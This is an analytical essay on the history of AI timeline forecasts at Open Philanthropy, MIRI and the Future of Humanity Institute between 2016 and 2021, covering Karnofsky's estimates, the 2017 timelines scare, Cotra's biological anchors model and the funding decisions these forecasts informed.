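In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more "with moderate robustness", and at 1% or more "with high robustness". He meant that he was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would produce an estimate of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would produce at least 1%.

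Both numbers are lower limits on the probability that transformative AI would arrive early, and neither implies a median date. Karnofsky also thought it quite plausible that transformative AI was more than 100 years away.

The comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions is hard to apply, so Karnofsky added a more detailed definition. AI would count as transformative if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that brings about such a transition. It would also count if it could do, at roughly human cost, the work that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages in 2016. Surveillance systems, autonomous weapons or other AI technology would qualify if they caused the transition themselves. AI could therefore be transformative while lacking many human abilities, so a 10% estimate is a weaker claim than it would be for AGI.

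He used the 1% figure to answer an old objection of his own. Supporters of the Singularity Institute used to tell him that even a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe justified a donation, and he had always rejected this kind of argument, known as Pascal's Mugging. He didn't want anyone to read "at least 10%" as a polite way of saying that nobody knows. To show that he could tell 10% from smaller numbers, he gave two other developments a chance of 5% or less over the same 20 years: meat grown from stem cells that could compete with ordinary meat, and an extremely effective drug against a broad range of cancers.

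### Where the 10% came from

Karnofsky started with surveys of experts. Muehlhauser reviewed the evidence on AI timelines for Open Philanthropy in 2016 and found only one survey of a sensible group of people. In it, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked the 100 most cited living AI researchers when AI would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

| Chance that such AI exists | Median answer | Mean answer |
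|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2024 | 2034 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2072 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2168 |

Both dates in the top row fall before 2036, so the survey supports Karnofsky's number. He gave the survey little weight because he thought the answers were off the cuff. Researchers who answer such surveys may be unusually enthusiastic about AI, which would make their forecasts too early, but they may also have forgotten to allow for the money and people entering their field, which would make them too late. Muehlhauser suspected that people with no idea when a technology will arrive may say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner looks reckless and anything later looks overconfident. Consistent with this, the typical published forecast had slipped by about a year for every year that passed. His own 70% interval for human-level AI ran from 10 to 120 years, which is compatible with a wide range of probabilities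 for 2036.

Trends in computer hardware were even less help. The usual method is to estimate how much computation a human brain does and work out when a machine of equal power will be affordable. By one calculation such a machine was already available for about $3 an hour, while others gave dates as late as 2087. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by many orders of magnitude, and most of the AI scientists Muehlhauser had spoken to expected software to be the real obstacle. Engineers have probably had the computing power of a honeybee's brain for some time, for example, but they can't build a tiny robot that looks after itself outdoors. The hardware evidence also isn't independent of the surveys, since many experts knew the famous hardware forecasts and may have based their answers on them.

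A review of what AI still couldn't do persuaded Karnofsky most. Three of his technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, spent several months listing "core open problems", kinds of human reasoning that researchers had failed to reproduce. Three more early-career researchers joined them after a meeting at Open Philanthropy's offices. The group discussed how someone might solve each problem and what might slow that work down. The list didn't look especially long. Some problems might share a solution, and improvements in deep learning, the technique of training many-layered neural networks that was behind most of the recent progress, might solve many of them. None clearly needed many breakthroughs or decades of trial and error. Karnofsky thought there was a real possibility that one to three more advances as general as deep learning would be enough for transformative AI.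 Taken together, the researchers' estimates implied at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

Karnofsky trusted this exercise because it broke the question into parts, which the surveys had not done, and because he could listen to the arguments. When he suggested abilities that seemed especially hard for a machine, such as creativity, he found that his advisers had already thought about them in much more depth. He wrote that a longer and more varied list of problems, or lower estimates from the advisers, could have led him to a much lower probability. This counts in the exercise's favour, because someone who makes up a forecast to justify a decision would not usually list findings that would have undermined it.

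It was also the part of the case that outsiders were least able to check. The list was unpublished when Karnofsky wrote. The three advisers were his close friends and fairly junior, and he didn't expect readers to share his conclusion unless they had advisers they trusted as much. He acknowledged that six people who can't name a major obstacle may have failed to think of it. He also admitted that he might well have believed the overexcited AI forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s if he had been around then. Open Philanthropy's biological anchors report tested the estimate more explicitly in 2020.

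### What he would have done without the forecast

In the post that made the case for the new priority, Karnofsky wrote that if he had thought the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was negligible, AI would still be important enough for a focus area, "but we would not be prioritizing it as highly". He wrote nearly the same thing in the companion post on timelines, but said there that AI would "probably" still be a focus area.

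This only partly fits anticipatory field-building. By Karnofsky's account, Open Philanthropy would still have had an AI programme without the forecast, though a smaller one, because other considerations also favoured it. The forecast helps to explain how much attention AI got in 2016.

He had long thought AI important and neglected, but his biggest reservation was that nothing useful could be done so early. In particular, he had put a lot of weight on the argument that AI methods would change so much before AI became transformative that early technical research would be irrelevant. A real chance of transformative AI within 20 years weakens this argument, since the methods of 2036 might still resemble those of 2016. So the forecast made the cause look more tractable as well as more urgent. But conversations about open technical problems had also convinced him that there was plenty worth doing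 "regardless of how long" transformative AI took, a reason that would have held even if the forecast had been longer.

This statement is more credible because it dates from the start of the programme and includes the concession that AI would have been a focus area even without the forecast. Someone who wanted to present the forecast as decisive would have had no reason to add that.

Karnofsky's statement is limited evidence because he was describing how he would have acted in a situation that never arose, and people are often wrong about that. He also didn't say how much money or time "as highly" meant. He compared a chance of at least 10% with a chance of roughly zero, which leaves open what he would have done at 5% or 30%. The same sentence could have come from a funder who adjusts effort in proportion to the probability or from one who only checks that the probability exceeds some minimum.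 The statement is about how the forecast affected his priorities, so it can't show what had changed the forecast.

Between March 2015 and May 2016, AI rose from Open Philanthropy's second tier of causes to its largest bet. Karnofsky's timelines changed in those 14 months, but so did the case for more funding. The grant competition had shown that there were more good proposals than money to fund them. Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI, a new research company, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other private funder on a similar scale. These developments largely resolved the concern that the field was too crowded, and they would have raised AI's ranking under any forecast.

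### What AI milestones contributed

The case for the forecast did cite milestones. Dewey listed recent results, chosen by how much they had impressed or surprised academic AI researchers. He left out self-driving cars and IBM Watson's victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which had impressed the public more than the specialists. On a standard image recognition test, the best program's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below a trained human's 5.1%. The error rate for transcribing recorded telephone conversations fell from about 24% to 8% between 2011 and 2015. In 2015 a single system reached human-like scores on many Atari video games without special tuning for each one. AlphaGo beat a professional Go player in October 2015 and the champion Lee Sedol the following March.

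These results mattered to Karnofsky because one fairly simple method, deep learning, had produced most of them. If it could handle images, speech and games, it might handle much more, and there would then be fewer open problems than there seemed to be. To that extent the forecast was a response to milestones, specifically the ones that had surprised experts. But those results had accumulated over five years, and it is hard to identify any one of them as the trigger.

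AlphaGo is the easiest milestone to rule out as a cause, because Open Philanthropy had raised the priority of AI by September 2015, a month before the program first beat a professional and half a year before the match that made it famous. Karnofsky also thought it debatable whether AlphaGo should count as a surprise, given the money and hardware that had gone into it. The match may still have made the May 2016 announcement easier to write.

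Deep learning made AI look more dangerous to him, as well as closer. As he learned more about it, and about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results, he came to think that agents might be much easier to build than tools. Both techniques also seemed to make it very hard to see how a system reaches its answers. These were two of the things he had been optimistic about in 2012. His greater concern was a reason for a direct response.

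Karnofsky learned from the two events he ranks highest, the reception of *Superintelligence* and the conference, that the experts had no good answer to Bostrom. Neither event was a milestone or a forecast, but milestones may have contributed to what he saw. MIRI had made similar arguments for years without much success, and deep learning began advancing quickly shortly before Bostrom tried again, so AI researchers may have been readier to listen. But Karnofsky also thought the book stated the argument more clearly and carefully than MIRI had, which could also explain the difference. The retrospective doesn't contain enough evidence to separate these explanations. If recent progress made researchers receptive, milestones contributed more to the decision than Karnofsky's ranking suggests.

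### Staff time before grants

The "bet" Open Philanthropy placed on AI in 2016 was mainly one of senior staff time, which Karnofsky considered scarcer than money. He saw few "shovel-ready" grants, meaning ones that needed little investigation, and warned that it could be a long time before he was recommending large amounts. In Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, AI gets Dewey full time and a significant part of the time of Karnofsky and his colleague Nick Beckstead. The other three main causes get targets in dollars. Karnofsky, in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, reported the results:

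| Cause | Target for 2016 | Grants recommended in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | at least $10 million | a bit over $21 million |
| Criminal justice reform | at least $10 million | about $20 million |
| Farm animal welfare | at least $10 million | about $15 million |
| Risks from advanced AI | none | about $11 million |

AI ranked last among these causes by grants. About half of the AI money, $5.56 million, went to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and another $2.4 million went to a machine learning institute in Montreal. The Future of Humanity Institute received about $2 million and MIRI $500,000. Grants to academic centres suit a funder who is planning for the next 20 years and sees little urgency in the next five.

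The grants are also a poor measure of how much higher a priority AI had become, because Open Philanthropy was increasing its grantmaking overall. Its total recommendations rose from under $20 million in 2015 to over $100 million in 2016. If the contribution to the Future of Life Institute was its only AI grant of 2015, AI's share of the total rose from about 6% to about 11%, a much smaller increase than the growth in dollars from $1.2 million to $11 million.

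Staff time is harder to count, but there are signs that AI took some of it from other work. One reason Open Philanthropy set no target for its scientific research programme in 2016 was that senior generalists were busy with AI. Yet Karnofsky reported at the end of the year that the work on AI had not forced him to cut or suspend any other top-priority work, so the effect can't have been enormous. Dewey (2017) told an audience in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* that the subject still took up a lot of senior staff time.

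If Karnofsky had thought the chance of early arrival was negligible, "not as highly" might have meant treating AI much like an ordinary focus area such as biosecurity, which had one specialist in charge and a grant budget. Dewey or someone like him might have made the grants while Karnofsky worked on something else. The grant total for 2016 might not have been very different.

### The echo chamber and other risks

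Karnofsky published a list of reservations with the announcement. He acknowledged that his probability estimate was debatable and that he couldn't share all the information behind it. Talk of AI risk might feed alarming press coverage and lead to premature regulation. AI companies and academics might do all the useful safety work themselves, or catastrophic accidents might be easy to prevent. Planning for a technology so distant and poorly understood might also be futile.

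He also saw a risk that he was in an "echo chamber", with his closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community reinforcing his views. He had good reason to worry. He shared a house with Beckstead, who had come from the Future of Humanity Institute. Muehlhauser, who reviewed the evidence on timelines, had run MIRI. Dewey had helped administer the Future of Life Institute's grant competition before Open Philanthropy hired him. One applicant to that competition was a paid scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy and a friend of several of its staff. Karnofsky thought his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part in his change of mind, but he was not the best person to judge that.

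The people who gave Karnofsky the estimate of at least 10% belonged to, or were friendly with, the community that had been urging him to take up the cause since 2007. That community's influence could have produced both the forecast and the decision. In that case, a lower estimate from the same advisers might have changed the announcement less than Karnofsky supposed, because the other people he trusted would still have recommended AI.

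In the months before the announcement, Open Philanthropy asked for 35 conversations with AI researchers it didn't already know well, making a particular effort to find critics. It had held 25 of them by the time Karnofsky wrote. It met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected and came away slightly more positive about the cause. But most of these researchers had spent little time on the question, and a few prominent researchers he suspected were highly sceptical declined to talk.

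## The turn to shorter timelines in 2017

During 2017, many people working on AI safety came to expect AGI much sooner than they had a year or two earlier. The philosopher William MacAskill called this the "Great AI Timelines Scare of 2017" in a December 2025 comment on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). If funders adjust their giving to their forecasts, a change this large should have changed their budgets. MIRI and Open Philanthropy both published explanations of major decisions in spring 2017, so it is possible to check whether it did.

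### What alarmed people

MacAskill remembers that a couple of leading safety researchers, whom he doesn't name, began arguing that AGI might be five years away. They thought scaling up existing methods would achieve a great deal, an early form of what people later called the scaling hypothesis. MacAskill now thinks they were right about the direction of AI but far too aggressive about dates. Many other people, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff, expected AGI in 10 to 20 years. MacAskill adds that AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero had "freaked people out".

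AlphaZero, which applied AlphaGo's approach to chess and shogi, can't have started the scare, because MIRI (2018) was still listing it as news in its January newsletter. AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol was already a year old by the spring of 2017. MacAskill was recalling these events eight years later, and has probably conflated announcements made over a year or more.

*The First Circle* (2018), which Zvi Mowshowitz wrote much closer to the events, describes a February 2017 gathering about AGI where people he deeply respected were calmly and deliberately "freaking out" about how little time was left. He wondered whether they were overreacting to AlphaGo or to Donald Trump's election. He also thought they might have been used to worrying far more than the public did, and have raised their own alarm to keep the gap once Elon Musk and other prominent people became worried too. After several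 days he decided that the previous year's events justified shorter timelines, but that people had overreacted. He blamed this largely on an information cascade, in which people adopt a view because others seem to hold it, and each convert makes the view look better supported.

Raymond Arnold described his change of mind in *Taking AI Risk Seriously* (2018). In 2016 he would have guessed that AGI was 25 to 100 years away. By 2018 he thought ten years plausible and thirty quite likely. He cited AlphaGo Zero, a later version of the Go program, as concrete evidence that progress could be faster and simpler than expected. But he admitted that an embarrassing share of his estimate came from what smart people he respected seemed to think, and that those people might also be adopting their views from others.

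If Mowshowitz and Arnold were right, a milestone that persuaded a few respected researchers could have changed the timelines of many people who hadn't drawn conclusions from it themselves. Much of the response wouldn't appear in grant totals. Arnold thought that donations were useful but that the field needed people more. He passed on advice from Andrew Critch, founder of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, that someone with three years of savings should quit their job and study AI full time.

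### Eight forecasts from Oxford

The most precise numbers come from the Future of Humanity Institute. In 2017 Ord asked well-known colleagues there to draw a curve showing how likely they thought AGI was to exist by each future year. Nobody saw anyone else's curve during the exercise, and Bostrom didn't take part.

Ord gave the eight medians as 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle of the group is 2034, which was then 17 years away and was Ord's own date. It stays at 2034 if you leave out any one person. The mean is about 2041 because two people gave much later dates.

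Ord published these dates more than eight years later, in an argument about whether Oxford's effective altruists had held bad timelines, and they supported his side. But he read them off the original curves, which makes them better evidence than a recollection. (MacAskill, relying on memory, put Ord's 2017 median at 15 years.) Ord also included the two late dates, which someone trying to look prescient might have left out. I trust the list as a record of what eight people drew, although outsiders can't inspect the curves and Ord didn't say how he defined AGI or chose the participants.

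The exercise recorded forecasts at only one point in time, so by itself it can't show that anyone's timelines had changed. Cotton-Barratt's 2015 paper offers a rough baseline. His colleagues' median estimate was that AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive within 20 years as in the following 50, which implies a chance of at most 18% by 2035. Two years later, six of Ord's eight participants put the chance by 2035 at 50% or more. The two groups may have contained different people with different kinds of AI in mind, but a gap this wide probably means that forecasts had changed.

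The institute's spending shows little sign of that update. FHI (2017), the institute's report on the first three months of the year, mentions that Bostrom had started a project on what the safety community could do if AGI came soon. The institute expected to spend about £1.3 million in 2017 and had budgeted for three new hires. Without further growth, its money would last until early 2020. Ord was preparing *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk. He recalled in *Broad Timelines* that he had hesitated to write it because AGI might be too close, but he went ahead.

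Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) records an award of $1,995,425 to the institute in March 2017. But Karnofsky had already counted it among the grants recommended in 2016, so the decision came before the scare.

### MIRI changes its research but not its budget

MIRI announced a forecast update outright. In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), it reported that its senior staff had reassessed their timelines since August 2016 and now thought shorter ones more likely. It gave four examples of what had moved them:

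- AI research was attracting more money and excitement, which would probably draw in more talented people.
- More researchers took general intelligence seriously, and leading companies had made it their stated goal.
- Research groups associated with AGI looked more profitable.
- AlphaGo had gone from being unable to beat the weakest professionals to dominating the best within months, without a new conceptual breakthrough.

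Only the last of these is a capability milestone. MIRI concluded from it that researchers had met surprisingly few obstacles in scaling up existing techniques, so AI might need fewer new ideas to rival people in other areas.

On average, MIRI's staff gave a moderately higher chance of AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. They disagreed with one another, and their combined estimate still left a "medium-to-high probability" that nobody would have built AGI by 2035. MIRI didn't publish the percentages, so nobody can calculate how much a funder with the same views should have changed its budget.

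MIRI concluded that if AGI came soon, few important new organisations would have time to enter the field, so relationships with existing ones, such as OpenAI and DeepMind, mattered more. It also concluded that AGI would then be more likely to resemble current machine learning, which changed the research worth doing. MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, handed off management and general communications to spend more time on research. MIRI began hiring software engineers to test safety ideas in code. It also decided to keep its new exploratory work private until at least late 2017, partly because publishing it might slightly speed up AGI and leave less time for safety research.

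These changes only partly fit a forecast-mediated response. MIRI said it was already moving in both directions for other reasons and that the update sped this up. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) likewise traces the plan for several research programmes to 2015, when MIRI hoped to start them once it could support a larger team. MIRI's existing agenda on advanced machine learning, which shorter timelines should have favoured, also shrank during the year. Its researchers left for other projects, and MIRI found the problems less tractable than it had hoped.

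Spending barely registered the update, as the figures in the strategy document and MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) show:

| | MIRI's annual spending |
|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.65 million |
| 2016 | $1.75 million |
| 2017, as projected in the 2016 fundraiser | $2–2.2 million |
| 2017, as projected in the strategy update | $2.1–2.5 million |
| 2017, actual | just under $2.1 million |

MIRI raised its spending projection slightly after the forecast update, but then spent within its earlier projected range. The departures from the machine learning agenda explain most of the shortfall, so MIRI may have wanted to spend more than it could.

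MIRI raised $5.85 million in donations in 2017, more than two and a half times its 2016 total and nearly three times what it spent. About 42% came in cryptocurrency, including $1.01 million from an anonymous donor and $764,970 from Buterin, during a boom that had made such donors rich. Other donations totaled about $3.4 million, up roughly $1.1 million from 2016. Open Philanthropy contributed about $750,000 of that increase by raising its payment from $500,000 to $1.25 million.

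That payment was part of a three-year, $3.75 million grant. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, Open Philanthropy attributed the increase largely to a very positive review of MIRI's work by an outstanding machine learning researcher. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an outsized endorsement. It cited neither timelines nor AI milestones. Shorter timelines may have influenced some individual donors, since the number of contributors rose by 38%, but they can't explain most of the new money.

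### Open Philanthropy's $30 million for OpenAI

The largest AI safety grant of the year went to OpenAI, which was trying to build advanced AI and was then a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy (2017) announced in March that it would give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money.

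Open Philanthropy wanted a close relationship with an organisation that employed top researchers and was explicitly working towards transformative AI. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. Such a relationship might make safety research more respectable, create jobs for people who wanted to do it, and give Open Philanthropy influence if transformative AI looked close.

Open Philanthropy cited timelines when explaining why the grant was so large. It thought AI risk would be "disproportionately important" if transformative AI came "sooner than expected (within 20 years, or perhaps even sooner)". In that case OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. The words "sooner than expected" suggest that Open Philanthropy still thought a later date more likely. It acted on the chance of early AI because it expected its money to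 matter most in that case, as in the calculation for Ruth and Hana.

Open Philanthropy reported no change in its forecast and cited no recent AI result, so the grant fits anticipatory field-building best. The fit is imperfect because the grant secured a board seat at one company, which is narrower than building a research field. OpenAI also influenced the timing by approaching Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied by proposing the larger partnership.

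A private forecast update could still have contributed. Open Philanthropy wrote that explaining its full thinking would be "prohibitively difficult". Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Karnofsky could easily have heard new arguments about timelines that were left out of the public explanation. The same relationships could have made a partnership attractive without any change in his forecast.

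Dewey's mid-2017 talk is the best evidence that Open Philanthropy's official forecast hadn't moved. Dewey still gave a chance of more than 10% by 2036, and kept the date fixed so that the forecast wouldn't slip by a year every year. But the organisation had changed how it used the forecast. Its staff increasingly believed that they could do the most good if AI came early, so they now asked whether each project would be useful if AGI arrived within about 20 years.

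Their main aim was still to grow a field. Dewey contrasted a world where transformative AI took everyone by surprise with one where experts had spent years criticising each other's work. Open Philanthropy could also measure a field's growth, whereas nobody can run repeated experiments on the long-term future. For technical safety, he wanted to fund professors, workshops and a new fellowship for doctoral students. He admitted that Open Philanthropy didn't know how to build a comparable field for AI strategy, the study of how governments and companies should act, because no academic discipline already trained suitable people.

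Dewey thought doctoral students were among the best investments even on short timelines, but by "short" he meant 20 years. A student who started in 2017 might finish around 2022, just as the most alarmed researchers expected AGI. He also said few other funders had entered the field over the past year, although attention to AGI had grown. Evidently, he had not seen AlphaGo's publicity bring in much new philanthropic money.

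In *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, Karnofsky put the year's AI grants at about $40 million, up from $11 million in 2016. Excluding OpenAI, the total was about $10 million, so the rest of the programme hadn't grown. He expected it could be several years before Open Philanthropy tried to increase its overall giving much further, a pace that would have made little sense to anyone who expected AGI by 2022.

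## The biological anchors report of 2020

By 2019 Open Philanthropy had been acting for three years on Karnofsky's estimate that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. The best support for that number was a private list of unsolved research problems. Ajeya Cotra, who had joined in 2016, spent more than a year building a model that anyone could open and change. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) used brains and evolution as guides to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI system, and then estimated when somebody could afford that much.

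### Why Open Philanthropy wanted a forecast

Open Philanthropy asked for the report. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 post by the blogger Scott Alexander, dates the request to 2020 and describes the result as likely to affect millions of dollars in funding. But Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, puts most of the work between May 2019, three months after the release of the language model GPT-2, and July 2020, a month after the release of GPT-3.

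So GPT-3 can't have prompted the project, although it came out in time for Cotra to use it as evidence. GPT-2 might have helped prompt it. But when Cotra discussed her reasons with the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021, she started from the 2016 estimate. Open Philanthropy suspected that the estimate was right and wanted to know whether there was a good argument for it.

She told Filan that the most important threshold was a chance in the "tens of percent" that transformative AI would arrive within 10 to 20 years. If the chance was that high, Open Philanthropy would put more resources into AI relative to other threats to humanity's survival, and into all such threats relative to its other causes. It could also make more specific grants, because it would have a fair chance of knowing which institutions would build the technology and roughly how. A good argument would also help persuade other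 people.

A negative answer would have changed more, since Open Philanthropy was already betting on a positive one. Cotra thought that if she had found no plausible route to transformative AI within 30 years, slower work would have become more attractive, such as programmes for high school students, attempts to influence political parties and broad education in careful reasoning. The organisation would have talked much less about AI, because the people worth reaching would have been the parents of future AI researchers.

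The report could in principle have counted against the programme, but it wasn't an independent check. Cotra worked for the funder, and the report grew out of discussions with the funder's technical advisers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. Amodei had also helped to produce the 2016 estimate.

### How much computing power would it take?

Since the 1990s, futurists such as Ray Kurzweil had predicted when human-level AI would arrive by estimating when a computer as powerful as a brain would become affordable, usually between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought they had underestimated how much computation it would take to find the right program. Modern AI developers find such programs through training, which adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, as the system works through examples.

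Cotra measured training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP. She asked how many it would take to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020. She defined a transformative system as one that could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

She took the brain's speed from a report by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith, whose central estimate was about 10^15 FLOP per second. Human inventions are often less efficient than their natural counterparts (a camera is bulkier and more expensive to make than an eye, and has fewer pixels), so she assumed that a transformative system would need about ten times the brain's power to run. That still left open how much computation it would take to train. Cotra considered six hypotheses, which she called biological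 anchors:

| Anchor | What training would resemble | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized neural network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | The same with feedback after years, but with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
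| Medium horizon | Training a brain-sized network that typically gets feedback after hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Training a brain-sized network that typically gets feedback after about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | Something more expensive than evolution | – | 10% |

The horizon is the length of time a system must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. For a language model that predicts the next word, the result is clear at once. For a program that plays the video game StarCraft, it may take a full ten-minute game. Cotra thought a transformative system would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and evolution may have taken a whole generation to test an animal's way of learning. That suggests a horizon of months or years. Human trainers could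 shorten it by rewarding promising early steps, and developers could do so by breaking long tasks into short ones. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

For the three neural network anchors she used this formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^0.8

In the medium-horizon anchor, to which Cotra gave the most weight, F is the computation the system does per second of experience, 10^16 FLOP. H is the horizon, with a middle value of 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds. P is the number of parameters, which she put at 3 × 10^14 based on the proportions of existing networks, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain. Theory and experiments suggested that the number of examples a network needs grows as P^0.8, so a network with ten times the parameters would need about six times the examples. K is a constant of about 1,700.

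K × P^0.8 is about 6.5 × 10^14 examples, each lasting 8.8 hours. Multiplying by F and H gives 2 × 10^35 FLOP. Cotra's median, which she calculated from a range of values for each input, is about seven times lower. That is a small difference in a forecast that spans about 22 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

The lifetime and evolution anchors don't need the formula. A brain doing 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or 32 years, does 10^24 FLOP in total. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, partly because AI systems need far more experience than people do. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, for example, had trained on the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes. For evolution, she assumed that 10^21 creatures, each with the brainpower of a tiny worm and doing 10,000 FLOP per second, were alive at any moment over 10^16 seconds. This estimate leaves out the computation needed to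 simulate their environment, so evolution may be a less secure upper limit than it looks.

Cotra also adjusted the forecast because certain milestones had not been reached. If a million dollars' worth of computing could produce a transformative system, she reasoned, some company would have built one. She therefore ruled out anything that took less computation to train than AlphaStar, about 10^23 FLOP, and reduced the probability of anything up to 10^27. This moved the median of the lifetime anchor from 10^27 to 10^28. She doubted the genome anchor for a similar reason. If it were right, a system that picked up new video games as fast as a person should have cost only a few million dollars to train. Her formula for ordinary neural networks put the cost at about $200 million, which would explain why nobody had built one.

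### When could anyone afford it?

The date moves closer as researchers find methods that need less computation, chips get cheaper, and companies become willing to spend more. According to Epoch AI, a research group that published a guide to the model in 2022, Cotra expected the required computation to halve every two to three years and the price of computation to halve every two and a half. She assumed that a company would spend about $1 billion on a single training run in 2025. Spending would then double every two and a half years, by the figure she gave Filan, until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

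The simplified calculation below for the medium-horizon anchor rounds every halving and doubling time to two and a half years and assumes that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020.

| | 2025 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17 | 6 × 10^18 | 10^20 |
| Spending on one training run | $1 billion | $16 billion | $256 billion |
| FLOP a company can afford | 4 × 10^26 | 10^29 | 2.6 × 10^31 |
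| FLOP required | 7.5 × 10^33 | 5 × 10^32 | 2.9 × 10^31 |

The median requirement for computing power becomes affordable in about 2045. Cotra repeated this calculation for the whole range of possible requirements. For each year, she added up the probabilities assigned to the requirements that would be affordable by then, and used the total as her estimate of the chance of transformative AI by that year. Affordability is only a proxy for arrival, because companies might lack suitable training data when they can first afford the computation, or might find a cheaper method before then.

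Cotra estimated a chance of about 15% that transformative AI would arrive by 2036, and a median of about 2050, rounded from the model's 2053. The 2036 figure was also approximate, since the version of the spreadsheet she had open while talking to Filan gave about 20%. That fell to 12% when she removed all future improvement in training methods, and rose to 25% when she made spending double every year.

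Open Philanthropy cared most about the probability of transformative AI arriving early, but Cotra had more confidence in the median. When she gave all six anchors equal weight as a check, the median hardly moved, but the probabilities of arrival within five and ten years changed considerably. Most of the criticism she received was about the weights, which she called the most subjective part of the exercise.

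The forecast also depends on how likely it is that some amount of computation in this enormous range would be enough without fundamental new ideas. Cotra put that at 90% in 2020. At 10%, the same model would give at most a 10% chance of transformative AI this century.

Cotra posted the report in September 2020 as a draft. In the accompanying note, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the estimates were "very much in flux" and that the conclusions didn't reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view. The report stayed a draft. She told Filan she was sick of it after working on it for so long. Some people she respected also worried that an official-looking version would spread on Twitter and encourage investment in AI capabilities.

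### A forecast without AI results

Open Philanthropy also approached the question without looking at what AI systems could do. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* (2021), Tom Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation when AI research began in 1956. Every year this person heard how many researchers and how much computing power the field used, and that nobody had built AGI yet. Davidson asked how likely this person should think AGI was by 2036, a year he chose so that readers could compare his answer with Karnofsky's 2016 estimate.

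He began with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for repeated trials. If something has failed to happen N times, the chance that it happens next time is 1 in N + 2. After 64 years without AGI, that gives 1 in 66 for 2021 and about 20% for the whole period to 2036. But the same rule implies that AI researchers had an even chance of building AGI in their first year. Davidson replaced the 2 with a larger number, m, to reflect how hard the task should have looked at the start:

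Chance of success next year = 1 / (N + m)

Davidson settled on an m of about 300. Ambitious scientific fields often reach their goals within decades, which supports a lower number, but very few technologies have transformed society, which supports a higher one. With m at 300, the chance is 1 in 364 for 2021 and about 4% by 2036. He then allowed for the field's unusually fast growth. Measuring progress by the number of researchers doubled the estimate to 8%, and measuring it by computing power raised it to 15%. His overall estimate was 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

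AGI is a higher bar than transformative AI, so an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 is compatible with Karnofsky's estimate. However, the bottom of Davidson's range is hard to reconcile with that estimate.

Davidson reached this number without using AlphaGo, GPT-3 or any other capability milestone, so someone unimpressed by any AI system could have arrived at an early probability close to the one Open Philanthropy was acting on. Milestones may still have affected the number indirectly, because companies were buying more computing power partly in response to the success of deep learning. The choice of m was also highly subjective, as Davidson stressed, and he knew which estimate readers would compare his with.

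### Yudkowsky's objection

In 2021 Yudkowsky published a long critique called *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. Karnofsky quoted much of it in his response, *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*.

Yudkowsky's main complaint was that the amount of computation needed depends on the method, and nobody knew which method would produce AGI. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had compared computers with brains and predicted human-level AI for 2010–2020. Yudkowsky thought Moravec had wrongly assumed that people with a given amount of computing power would know how to turn it into intelligence, and that Cotra had made the same assumption in a more elaborate calculation. If the first AGI used an unfamiliar design, her parameters and horizons might not describe it.

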